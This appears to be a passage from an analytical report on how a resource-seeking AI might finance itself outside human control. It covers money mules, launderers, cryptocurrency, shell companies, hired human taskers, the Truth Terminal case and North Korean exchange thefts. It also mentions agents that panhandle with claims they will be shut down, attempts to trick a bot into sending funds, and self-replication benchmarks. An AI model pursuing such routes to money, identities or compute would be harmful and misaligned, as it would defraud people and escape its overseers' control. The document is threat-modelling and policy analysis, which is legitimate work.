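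Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains, and 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80 per cent of the spam. But a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar and rent another server for as little as $30 a month. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and a bank, a payment processor and the card network all had to agree. Four months later, when Levchenko and colleagues bought from the main programmes again, many still used the same bank. Most of those that had switched had gone to another bank already on the list. Three of the large pharmacy programmes had moved to the only new bank, which was also in Azerbaijan.

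### What happened when banks closed the accounts

In late 2011 the owners of some well-known brands began to use this weakness. They bought counterfeits from spam shops, traced the payments to a bank and complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues were already buying from the same shops for *Priceless* (2012), and over two years they completed 429 purchases from 40 affiliate programmes, which used 30 banks between them. They also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints, so they could see what a programme did after one of its merchant accounts stopped working.

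| The programme's next order | Account had no complaint (185 accounts) | Account had a complaint (48 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A change of bank was much more common after a complaint than without one, but a complete failure to take payments was only slightly more common. These figures combine two trades with different results. Without a complaint, the share with no later success was 18 per cent in both trades. After a complaint, it was 38 per cent among sellers of counterfeit software and 13 per cent among pharmacies. The percentages for the complaint group rest on few cases, six software accounts and four pharmacy accounts. Accounts without complaints may also have closed because a bank had become nervous, so they do not show what happens without any pressure.

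The software sellers did worse because a large software maker pursued every programme and complained about each new account it found. One programme told its affiliates in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the software programmes had closed, but at least two survived by dropping that maker's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its sale. There were more pharmacies, they were more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough.

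Switching banks was expensive even when it worked. Banks and processors that accepted risky shops commonly held back 10 per cent of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A shop that sold $1 million of goods a month could have $600,000 tied up, and it might lose all of it if the account closed. McCoy and colleagues put the loss at more than $1 million in many cases.

The pharmacies also tried to identify people making test purchases. Some telephoned new customers, and others asked for a photograph of an identity document. Honest customers disliked this, and one affiliate complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through. Other programmes offered Western Union, PayPal or, in a few cases, Bitcoin instead of cards, apparently with little success. A ransomware group can insist on Bitcoin because its victim badly wants the data back, but a pharmacy's customer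 can buy from another shop. Whether a criminal business can do without banks therefore depends partly on how much pressure it can put on the people who pay it.

Disrupting payments has also worked against at least one other criminal trade. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that knock websites offline for a fee, and found that action against their payment channels limited what they could do and made accepting payments riskier. Google (2015) counted the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies among the successes of the researchers it worked with. The company had also raised the black-market price of Google accounts by 30 to 40 per cent by studying how criminals registered them in bulk. A criminal can absorb that increase much more easily than the loss of a bank.

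### What a money mule supplies

A thief who steals banking passwords has no shop, and so no merchant account to lose, but he still has to get the money out. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that this is far harder than stealing the password.

Their argument starts from Regulation E, an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it quickly. The bank must refund the rest. Suppose that anyone with a password could make a transfer that was both untraceable and irreversible. A dishonest customer could then send her savings to a secret account of her own, blame a thief, and collect a refund. Any customer could do this, and no bank could afford the refunds. So, they reasoned, banks must make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password, including one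 made by a thief.

Thieves use mules because the bank can reverse a transfer from the victim's account but not the mule's onward payment. In a typical case, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 through a service such as Western Union.

| | Before the bank discovers the theft | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
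| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up paying for the theft, or the bank bears the loss if the mule cannot pay. Many mules believe they have taken a real job handling payments for a foreign company, and learn otherwise when the bank demands the money.

The mule provides what the thief cannot easily produce from a computer. The mule has a name, backed in the United States by an official identity document and a Social Security number, and an existing bank account with no record of fraud. The mule can also sign for a transfer in person, and by signing becomes the one who owes the money and whom the police will visit first. Appearing in person matters less than it did in 2011 because many banks now open accounts online, but the account still has to be in a real person's name.

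Individual mules are useful only for fairly small sums. The journalist Brian Krebs, who interviewed more than 150 of them, found that most made a single transfer, worth a little under $10,000 to the thieves. At that rate, a $2 million theft would need more than 200 mules. Bigger thefts tend to need companies, because a private customer who suddenly received $2 million would attract attention, while companies routinely receive large payments from strangers. Somebody still has to register the company, act as its director and open its account.

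### Whether mules were the bottleneck

There is good evidence that the supply of stolen passwords did not limit bank theft. Over ten days, researchers watched the Torpig botnet collect 8,310 sets of banking details, or about 303,000 a year. If each mule made one transfer, thieves would have needed about 303,000 mules a year to use them all, for this botnet alone. In 2010, the security company Cisco claimed that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for each one the available mules could handle.

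Thieves also seem to have chosen targets by how easily they could move money out. Florêncio and Herley's *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper from about 2010, compared PayPal, which people use to pay strangers, with the investment firm Fidelity, where they keep their savings. Fidelity held about $1.3 trillion and protected online accounts with only a username and password. PayPal handled about $12 billion in 2007 and offered stronger protection. Yet 40 per cent of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks targeted any of the four largest American financial firms, which included Fidelity.

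Once a bank knew about a theft, it could often recover much of the money. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations in which the thieves took about $5 million in total and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. If mules took a tenth of the remainder, the thieves kept about 18 per cent of what they had stolen.

Taking the money slowly would not have helped much. A thief who wants $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, with at least an even chance that nobody notices any of them, needs

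(1 − p)^1000 > 0.5

where p is the chance that somebody notices a given transfer. That requires p to be below 0.07 per cent. An AI would have the patience to make a thousand small transfers, but each one would give the victim another chance to notice.

The evidence from prices is much weaker. Criminals offered stolen passwords for 5 per cent or less of the money in the accounts, which Florêncio and Herley took as a sign that emptying an account was the difficult part. But they also noted that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, and in earlier work they had explained the same low prices by the number of cheats in the market. It is also hard to tell from the evidence whether mules were scarce or banks were good at detecting fraud, because when a bank detects thefts faster, each mule becomes useless sooner and the thieves need more of them.

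The argument also covers only passwords stolen from American consumers. A fraudster who persuades the victim to make the transfer still needs an account to receive it, but he avoids part of the problem because the bank may treat the payment as authorised and refuse to refund it.

A more serious objection is that a resource-seeking AI could recruit and manage mules itself. Someone has to advertise the false jobs, answer applicants and reassure them when they become suspicious. Someone also has to judge how much money to send and how quickly, because a mule may keep a large sum and the bank may notice rapid transfers. Florêncio and Herley thought this might be harder than stealing passwords. An AI could do all of it remotely, for thousands of mules at once, so it could probably widen this bottleneck even though extra hacking skill would not.

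The AI would still run short of people eventually. To get $1 million a month at $8,100 per mule, it would have to recruit about 124 new mules every month. Each would soon learn that they owed the bank money and have a good reason to tell the police everything. Keeping 300 million copies running at $100 a month each would take 3.7 million new mules a month, more than even a very persuasive recruiter is likely to find.

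### Buying the service

An AI might not have to recruit anyone, because other criminals sell access to accounts. The spam trade already had such sellers. McCoy and colleagues describe middlemen who could register many shell companies, open merchant accounts in the companies' names and charge other businesses to pass payments through those accounts. Levchenko and colleagues found a payment provider that advertised "ready-made shell companies already incorporated, immediately available".

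The price depended on how much of the work the buyer left to somebody else:

| Service, around 2010 to 2012 | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Card payments for an ordinary low-risk shop | Under 2% of revenue |
| Card payments for a high-risk shop | 10% or more, plus monthly fees and up to $2 a transaction |
| A mule who forwards stolen money | About 10% of the transfer |
| Emptying an account whose password the buyer has already stolen | About 95% of the balance, if the asking prices for passwords are a guide |

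These prices are old, and today's launderers, especially those who handle cryptocurrency, may charge quite different fees. The range still helps to show when a fee would matter. If running one copy of an AI costs r dollars a month and the launderer takes a share f, the copy has to steal

r / (1 − f)

to pay for itself. The agent with a monthly bill of $1,200 would need to steal $1,333 a month at a fee of 10 per cent, which is hardly a burden. At 95 per cent it would need $24,000. The 95 per cent presumably pays for failed attempts and the risk of arrest as well as for scarcity, so it is probably close to the worst price an AI would face.

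An AI's own success could push it towards that price. Suppose that launderers can handle $10 million a month and human criminals already bring them that much. If an AI steals another $10 million, half of the combined total can't be laundered that month, and the thieves have to bid against each other. The AI might win, because its labour is cheap and it can survive on a smaller share, but much of what it gained would then go to the launderers. Higher fees would attract new launderers in time, just as the spam programmes found new banks over two years, but the AI could grow only as fast as launderers added accounts.

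The AI would also have to trust its launderers, since a launderer who keeps the money has little to fear from a client who cannot go to court. Human criminals have the same problem, but they may know the launderer's friends or where he lives, and they can threaten him in person. An AI that starts with nothing has no such connections. It could protect itself by dividing its money among many launderers and giving more business to those who returned it. A launderer who expects to earn $10,000 a month from a client for years has a good reason not to steal $50,000 from it today. He loses that reason when he is arrested, and he can then offer the police his records in return for a shorter sentence.

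Cryptocurrency might let an AI avoid these people altogether. If its victims pay in cryptocurrency and it can find someone to rent it servers for the same currency, it never has to convert the money into dollars. It would then be limited by how much compute such sellers have and how much they will rent to a customer they cannot identify.

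## Truth Terminal: how software without legal personhood holds money

Truth Terminal is an experimental chatbot that became known in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Its money was in cryptocurrency and came from gifts, so the case is a poor guide to what an AI could steal. It is more useful for understanding what it means for software to have money, which matters for any AI that might keep its proceeds in cryptocurrency to avoid relying on launderers.

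A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, a long secret number. Any person or program that has the key can move the coins, because the network does not check whether the user is human. A court or tax office will still look for a human or an organisation with legal title to the coins, regardless of who or what has the key.

### A gift, a stranger's token and a paper fortune

Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist, first had two copies of the AI model Claude talk only to each other. In their conversations, they made up a mock religion based on an obscene picture from early internet forums. He then further trained Llama, an openly available model, on text that included his own conversations with Claude. He connected the result, Truth Terminal, to an account on X, where it began posting in June 2024.

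Ayrey kept a good deal of control over the bot. According to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024), he filtered out racism and chose which messages it answered, but otherwise let it post what it liked. Ayrey insisted that the bot had written all of its posts itself, the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher reported in *Truth Terminal Founder*. But in the Collective Intelligence Project's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing between branches of possible text and steering towards the novel ones. Both accounts are probably true, with the bot producing the words and Ayrey influencing which of them the public saw.

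In some posts, the bot asked for money to write a book, fund a "laboratory of existential hope" in a forest and buy its own servers, according to the Argentine news site MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed the account and offered a grant. In a reply quoted by the Daily Dot, the bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on 9 July 2024, a date given in Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*. That would have covered an agent's bill of $1,200 a month for about three and a half years.

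MDZ reports that when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the bot posted a bitcoin address it had made up. Any coins sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The first purchase from the wallet was access to an image generator, for $1,000 paid to Ayrey.

In October a stranger created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, named after the mock religion. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value depends almost entirely on how much attention a joke attracts. A user of X invited the bot to post a wallet address so that people could send it GOAT, and the bot promoted the token to its followers. The bot soon held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth $1 million when the price reached $0.52 and $1.64 million at the later price of $0.85. At the later price, the whole supply was worth almost $900 million, so the bot held about 0.2 per cent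 of it.

Many people believed that the AI had launched the GOAT token itself. Protos called this a fake news story, since Ayrey had said that neither he nor the bot created it. Andreessen's own firm also said an anonymous developer created the token (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). The belief that an AI was writing the posts still affected the price. Lazar describes how GOAT plummeted when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing them.

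The bot's holdings later grew, at least on paper. MDZ puts them at $66 million when all GOAT tokens together were worth $1 billion. At that valuation, 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth only about $2 million. If the $66 million figure is right, nearly all of it must have been tokens that arrived later, including other memecoins that people sent in the hope that the bot would mention them. Nobody could have sold $66 million of such tokens at the quoted prices, because a large sale drives the price down.

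### Who held the keys

Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment. Legally, this is probably right, because a gift needs a recipient who can own things. Sources disagree about the bot's practical access to the money. MDZ reports that Ayrey gave it access to the bitcoin wallet but not to the later wallet that held GOAT. Lazar, writing within days of the boom, held that it could act only through Ayrey. This disagreement hardly affects who controls the money, because whoever runs the bot's software can revoke any access he has given it.

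Ayrey acknowledged at the time that he managed the wallet and promised to transfer it to a trust or something similar. According to *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025), he found after a review that he was legally responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to manage both (ChainCatcher, *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, 2025). He called it a short-term solution and said the long-term goal was to make the bot an autonomous entity.

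The arrangement still seemed to be in place in June 2026, when MDZ named the organisation as Truth Collective, a non-profit that administers the assets because no legal framework lets the bot do so. Neither outlet cites a founding document, so it remains uncertain who sits on the board and what rules bind them. The basic structure is an old one in which an organisation made up of people owns property and uses it for the benefit of something that cannot own any, as a charity might look after a historic ship.

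MDZ writes that the bot cannot spend any money, but people can spend it on the bot's behalf. On 21 January 2025, the people managing its wallets sold part of its holding in another memecoin to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would move the market. They put some of the proceeds into GOAT. The foundation could also hire staff, make grants and buy specialised chips. But the bot cannot compel the foundation or the managers to do anything. If the foundation spent everything on something the bot had argued against, the bot could not sue. It could complain to its 250,000 followers, which might embarrass the managers.

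The human keyholder, Ayrey, protected the money. Many people wrote messages containing instructions meant to trick the bot into sending them its funds. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because every transfer had to go through Ayrey. An AI that held its own keys would not have this safeguard, and one successful trick could empty its wallet with no bank to reverse the payment.

The case gives some support to the version of the takeover argument in which an AI recruits human allies. Ayrey told CIP that the bot had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf. But he had built the bot and profited from its fame. People gave him personally 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 in late October 2024. A resource-seeking AI would have to find an equally willing person who had not created it and, preferably, could not switch it off.

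### What a bank asks for

Before an American bank opens an account, it must obtain the customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then verify this information. The legal term "person" covers companies and trusts but not software. Businesses that hold cryptocurrency for customers, in "hosted wallets", have similar duties. People who keep the keys to their own wallets don't have to identify themselves to anybody, because they can use the network without going through a business.

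Software with a wallet would have difficulty buying some things. Truth Terminal might be able to buy the servers on its wish list with cryptocurrency, but the forest would need an owner whose name could go in the land register. Employing staff, insuring a building or recovering a debt in court would also require a human or an organisation as the legal party.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how well models handle such obstacles. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing the copy on new computers and keeping it running. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, include renting computers from cloud providers and passing identity checks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half of the time in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten tries at each task.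 The models could rent computers but struggled with identity checks.

Those scores are out of date. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent, but it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

A model that improves at these tests gets better at passing for a person, but it does not gain an identity of its own. The account it opens is in the name of a real person, who may notice, or an invented one, who has no history for the bank to find. If the bank discovers the deception, it can close the account and freeze the balance. A human criminal who opens an account in a false name runs the same risk, but he can keep his savings in another account under his real name.

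Payment systems designed for AI agents remove part of the problem. The exchange Coinbase introduced one in 2025 called x402, after the web status code 402, "payment required". When an agent requests something from a website, such as data, the site replies with a price. The agent repeats its request with a payment attached, usually in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar), and receives the data. The agent needs no card or account with the seller.

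This makes it easier for software to spend money it already has, in small amounts and with sellers who have joined the system. A resource-seeking AI would still have to get the money first. It would also depend on the stablecoin's issuer, which can freeze the coins at any address if the police or a court ask it to. In that respect, stablecoins resemble bank deposits more than bitcoin does.

### A company with nobody in it

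An AI might get a legal identity by controlling a company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the law already allowed this. A person would set up a limited liability company and become its only member, or owner. The company's operating agreement would commit it to doing whatever a specific program decided. The person would then resign, leaving the program in control of a company that could own property, sign contracts and sue.

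Another legal scholar, Matthew Scherer, disputed Bayern's reading of the law and doubted that courts would accept a company that existed only to give rights to software. Many states' laws also assume that a company will have members, and some require it to wind up after 90 days without any.

Lynn LoPucki, a specialist in company law, thought in 2018 that Bayern's method would work, and this worried him. He expected software-controlled companies to prosper first in crime, because they would have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies there. Governments would have trouble noticing them, since American states often did not know who controlled the companies they registered.

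Even if LoPucki is right about company law, the AI would still have to deal with banks. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2018, a bank opening an account for a company has to identify any individual who owns at least a quarter of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company without members has no owners to name, but the bank will still ask for a manager. An AI could recruit somebody to fill that role, but it would then depend on that person much as Truth Terminal depended on Ayrey.

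The company would be most useful for things that need a legal owner but not a bank. For example, it could lease a building and pay the rent in cryptocurrency if the landlord agreed. But the company would also make the AI easier to find. Unlike an anonymous wallet, a registered company has an address where courts can deliver documents, and it can be dissolved by a judge.

### Hiring a person for the afternoon

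For many purposes, an AI needs a human only briefly, to sign a form or attend a meeting. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people, whom he calls taskers, through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. An agent can use taskers to handle objects, observe places and appear in person, without waiting for advances in robotics.

On the ordinary sites, a human user has to give the agent a payment card or a login, so an AI without an owner would need to borrow or steal one. A newer platform, RentAHuman, lets agents connect directly and relies on cryptocurrency. Krook found requests there to take photographs, taste food and attend meetings in person. One request was for someone to bring an agent's user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Krook notes that the platform discloses little about how it operates or is funded, and that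 some users call it a scam. RentAHuman is better evidence that such a market can exist than that an AI could find reliable helpers there.

Carrying a drink across Barcelona is also very different from lending someone a name, because the errand is over in half an hour and leaves the tasker with no further obligations. A person who becomes a company director or receives money as a mule remains answerable for it long afterwards. People will therefore probably demand much more money to lend their names than to run an errand, and they have more reason to ask who is paying them.

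A hired person may not know that he is taking part in a crime. An AI could divide the work so that each tasker saw only a harmless piece, much as Conti gave each coder one module. Under the principle of innocent agency, English law treats whoever gets an unwitting helper to commit a crime as the offender. When an AI gives the instructions, that offender would be something with no legal personhood and, in law, no mind capable of criminal intent. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term that the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm by machines that nobody could foresee or control.

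He proposes to close the gap by making the people around the AI liable:

| Party | Basis of liability in Krook's proposal |
| --- | --- |
| User who instructs the agent | Strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge; a separate offence of knowingly getting round a model's safeguards |
| Tasker | Strict liability for risks that are common knowledge |
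| Developer | Duties of corporate governance, and strict liability for public harm and systemic risk |
| The AI itself | None, because he finds the idea impractical |

Krook considers three situations, all involving a user: an agent that exceeds lawful instructions, an agent whose user is anonymous, and a team of agents whose user wants a crime committed. If nobody had instructed the AI, only the taskers and the developer would be left to hold liable, and someone might have stolen the model's weights from the developer. The law's treatment of taskers would then matter a great deal. Strict liability would be harsh on someone who honestly believed he was running an errand, but it would make people more careful about anonymous clients and so raise the price of the help an AI needs most.

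### Earning money lawfully

An AI that can hire people can also try to earn the money to pay them. Truth Terminal did something like this, because memecoin creators kept sending it tokens in the hope that it would mention their coins, which is close to selling advertising. This arrangement also shows why lawful business tends to need a responsible person. Protos points out that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had to comply with rules on truth in advertising and on promoting investments. Somebody also has to pay tax on the gains.

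*AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes other agents that bombarded people with requests for $20 and claimed that they would otherwise be shut down. Some pretended to be children, so some of this income would be unlawful. An agent with a monthly bill of $1,200 would need 60 such gifts a month, or two a day. If one message in 5,000 brought in $20, it would have to send 10,000 messages a day. A single agent could do that, but if thousands did, people would soon learn to ignore them. Truth Terminal received $50,000 from one donor partly because nothing quite like it had asked before.

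Freelance work might offer steadier pay if agents have improved enough since their low score in the 2025 Remote Labor Index. An agent would still need somewhere to receive its wages, and the larger freelance sites verify workers' identities. It might use the account of a human who keeps a share of the pay. If the human kept 30 per cent, the agent would have to earn about $1,714 a month to cover its $1,200 bill.

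The human holding the money could also keep all of it, and the AI would have no legal remedy. But satisfied customers don't call the police or ask a bank to reverse a payment, so lawful income would let an AI grow for years without giving anyone a reason to look for it, which a criminal could seldom do.

### The courts that criminals cannot use either

Lacking legal personhood would not put an AI at a great disadvantage to human criminals, who cannot take a dishonest launderer or affiliate to court either. An AI would also lose no legal protection by turning to crime, because it has none to begin with.

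An AI is at a disadvantage because human criminals also have lives outside the crime. A ransomware programmer has a passport, an apartment and perhaps an ordinary bank account with his wages in it. If the business collapses, he can take a lawful job under his own name, and he can sign documents in front of an official when he needs to. An AI has no lawful identity or body, so it has to rely on someone else to supply an identity and appear in person, and it has to pay for a replacement if that person leaves.

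Since this handicap affects lawful business more than crime, it could push an AI towards crime even if the AI was not especially good at it. The following monthly figures are invented:

| | Human | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful income | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Criminal income | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected cost of being caught | $3,000 | $500 |
| Criminal income less that cost | $3,000 | $1,500 |

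The AI earns less than the human from both lawful work and crime, but it does better with crime than with lawful work, while the human does better with lawful work. LoPucki's prediction may therefore be correct without supporting the claim that an AI could earn at least as much as human criminals do, since an AI can have a strong incentive to steal even if it earns little by stealing.

The $500 in the table stands for lost accounts and servers, because the police cannot imprison software. Krook discusses a British example of this immunity, in which a chatbot encouraged a young man who told it he planned to kill the Queen. The police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Krook thinks a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as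 an accessory, but the court convicted only the young man.

Without a suspect to arrest, investigators can't punish anyone, and they lose a chance to stop the operation at once and to obtain passwords or testimony against others. An AI with copies in several countries would keep working after police seized one of its servers. However, investigators can read the files saved on the seized server, which may include the AI's plans, contacts and wallet keys, whereas a human suspect can refuse to answer questions.

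The AI's money would also be easy to seize in law, if not in practice. In the United States, the government can bring a civil forfeiture case against property itself, and anybody who wants the property back has to show a legal interest in it, which an AI could not do. The authorities would still need the key to the wallet, or the cooperation of an exchange or stablecoin issuer that could freeze the coins.

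The AI's immunity also weakens as it hires people to do what it cannot. The police can arrest and question any director, tasker or mule. If each helper has a 1 per cent chance each month of being caught and cooperating, an AI with one helper has an 11 per cent chance of losing its secrecy within a year. With ten helpers, the chance is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70 per cent. The AI can limit the damage by telling each helper very little, but a director has to know which company he directs, and a mule knows where the money went next.

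## The Bybit theft: what stolen money is for

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to the North Korean state in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Unlike most cybercriminals, who steal to live better, North Korea's hackers steal for a government with long-term plans for the money. This makes them the closest human counterpart to a resource-seeking AI that would save what it stole for later. The case helps show how fast such a thief can grow, and whether money is what an AI would lack.

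### How much the thieves kept

According to *The Bybit Hack* by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, the hackers sent at least $160 million through illicit channels within 48 hours. By 26 February they had moved more than $400 million. A thief who relied on money mules, each moving $8,100, would have needed almost 20,000 of them for the first $160 million.

CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* describes that $160 million as laundered, but much of the early movement was only from one cryptocurrency into another. By 20 March the hackers had converted about 86 per cent of the stolen ether into bitcoin, which is harder to trace, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. TRM Labs found in late February that most of the bitcoin the hackers had bought had not moved, and thought they might be preparing to sell large amounts through private dealers.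 None of these figures measures how much the hackers turned into money they could spend freely.

In August 2026, almost 18 months after the theft, Bybit (2026) reported that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and other businesses had frozen another $30.5 million. Together, these sums are only about 5 per cent of what was stolen. Bybit published these figures while announcing a lawsuit against North Korea and had reason to make its efforts look successful, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher.

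On 29 October 2026 hackers took an even larger sum, about $6.3 billion, from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in a theft the FBI also attributed to North Korea. This time Tether and Circle, which issue stablecoins, helped to freeze close to $3 billion within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Two weeks later, The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) put the frozen amount at more than $2.7 billion, or 43 per cent of the total stolen.

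| | Bybit, 2025 | Binance, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen | $1.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Recovered or frozen | $0.08 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Share recovered or frozen | 5% | 43% |
| Still beyond reach | $1.4 billion | $3.6 billion |

Freezing the money is much quicker than returning it, and is enough to stop the thief from spending it, whoever eventually gets it. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture case on 23 November, and in early December The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described the return of $28 million as the first major recovery.

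Two thefts are too few to show that thieves lose a larger share of bigger hauls. The Binance haul may have contained more stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, and the companies had gained experience from Bybit. The hackers still had about two and a half times as much money out of reach after Binance as after Bybit.

### Missiles and a Lamborghini

The Korea Times reports that M. Scott Proctor of the US Justice Department said North Korea "bankrolls its rogue regime and illicit weapons program" with stolen cryptocurrency. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, writes that American agencies have repeatedly called such thefts a major source of money for the country's weapons and military programmes.

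These officials work for a government hostile to North Korea, and Proctor's statement doesn't separate money for the regime from money for weapons. That division may not mean much, because if stolen money pays for a palace, the state can spend what it had budgeted for the palace on missiles. The general claim is plausible, since sanctions leave North Korea with few other ways to earn foreign currency, but we can't infer from it how much of the $1.5 billion went to weapons.

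Private criminals spend more visibly. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA, 2019) identified Maksim Yakubets, a Russian whom American prosecutors had charged with hacking and bank fraud, as the head of a group called Evil Corp. It reported that he drove a customised Lamborghini with a number plate that translates as "Thief" and that his wedding cost more than £250,000.

The agency put British losses to the group's malware at hundreds of millions of pounds. Even if the group had kept only £100 million, the wedding would have cost 0.25 per cent of that. So the car and the wedding are good evidence that Yakubets lived well, but they reveal little about what share of the proceeds the group's members spent on themselves. Some of the money went back into the business, since Evil Corp employed specialists and used a network of launderers in Britain.

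### What saving is worth

The share matters because of compound growth. Suppose that a thief's capital earns a return r each year, and that he puts a share s of the profit back into the business and spends the rest. His capital then grows each year by a factor of

1 + rs

and after t years it has grown by (1 + rs)^t. With a return of 50 per cent, the results are:

| Share of profit reinvested | Growth in capital over 5 years | Over 10 years |
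| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Half | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
| All | 7.6 times | 58 times |

An AI has no use for a Lamborghini, so it could be in the bottom row while a human gang with the same skill and victims was in the top row. This is probably the best reason to think the record of human cybercrime underestimates what an AI could do.

The formula treats r and s as independent, but they may not be. Conti spent only a small part of its ransoms on staff. If it could not have used more money productively, its leaders gave up no growth by spending the rest on themselves. Perhaps some criminals buy cars because they have run out of good ways to invest in crime. In that case, an AI would gain much less from its thrift than the table suggests, unless it had something better to invest in. Compute might be a better investment if the extra copies of the AI it ran could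 find extra income.

North Korea isn't in the bottom row either. In the formula, money spent on weapons is consumption, because weapons may be useful to the government but don't help it steal more cryptocurrency. Only the money spent on hackers, computers and launderers counts as reinvestment, and outsiders don't know how much that is. So although North Korea comes closest to the AI in its motives, it doesn't show how fast a thief grows when he reinvests everything.

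### Whether the return holds up

The figures in the table also depend on a thief with ten times the capital still earning 50 per cent on it. North Korea's yearly totals are a rough test of this.

| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft listed | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $0.8 billion to $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion to $1 billion |
| 2025, to early October | Over $2 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | About $0.5 billion |
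| 2026 | At least $6.3 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion | Not known |

TRM Labs gives both figures for 2024. The lower one covers only attacks it attributes to North Korea with at least moderate confidence. Help Net Security reports the 2025 total, which comes from Elliptic, another tracing company.

The amount North Korea steals has risen since 2024, but one large theft each year explains the rise, so it isn't evidence of steady growth. Growth of 50 per cent a year from the higher figure for 2024 would have produced $2 billion in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026. North Korea stole $2 billion in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026. One theft made up about three-quarters of the 2025 total, and one made up all of the known amount in 2026. The rest of the 2025 total came from more than thirty other hacks. It was no larger than in 2024 and may have been half as large.

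The totals follow this pattern because the size of a theft depends mainly on how much the victim holds, and only loosely on how much the thief invests. In 2016 North Korean hackers tried to take $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million. The Bybit theft in 2025, at about $1.5 billion, was roughly 18 times as large. In the nine years between the two thefts, cryptocurrency exchanges came to hold enormous sums that software could move in minutes, which probably explains more of the increase than reinvestment does.

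This partly supports the argument that an AI could take over. A thief whose income depends on the victim's wealth doesn't have to build up slowly from $1,000 to $1 billion, and an AI with little capital might get there in one theft. But it couldn't count on a second theft of that size, because only a limited number of exchanges hold billions of dollars, and each large theft gives the others a reason to improve their security.

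The return also has to fall at some point. If the amount North Korea steals each year grew by 50 per cent annually from its 2026 level, it would reach $48 billion in 2031, near the top of the range of $15 billion to $60 billion a year for all the world's cybercrime.

### Buying something that the seller can switch off

Cash works well for buying things for private use. A dealer who has sold a car has no further control over it and doesn't much care who drives it. But most buyers of compute rent it, so the chips stay in the supplier's building and the supplier can disconnect a customer at any time.

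The policy researchers who defined the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent in March 2026 also considered how one might get compute. Each way has its own obstacle:

| Way of getting compute | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- |
| Renting from a large cloud provider by the hour | Identity checks, limits on new accounts and monitoring for fraud |
| Renting on a decentralised market, where many owners offer machines for cryptocurrency | A small supply of high-end chips |
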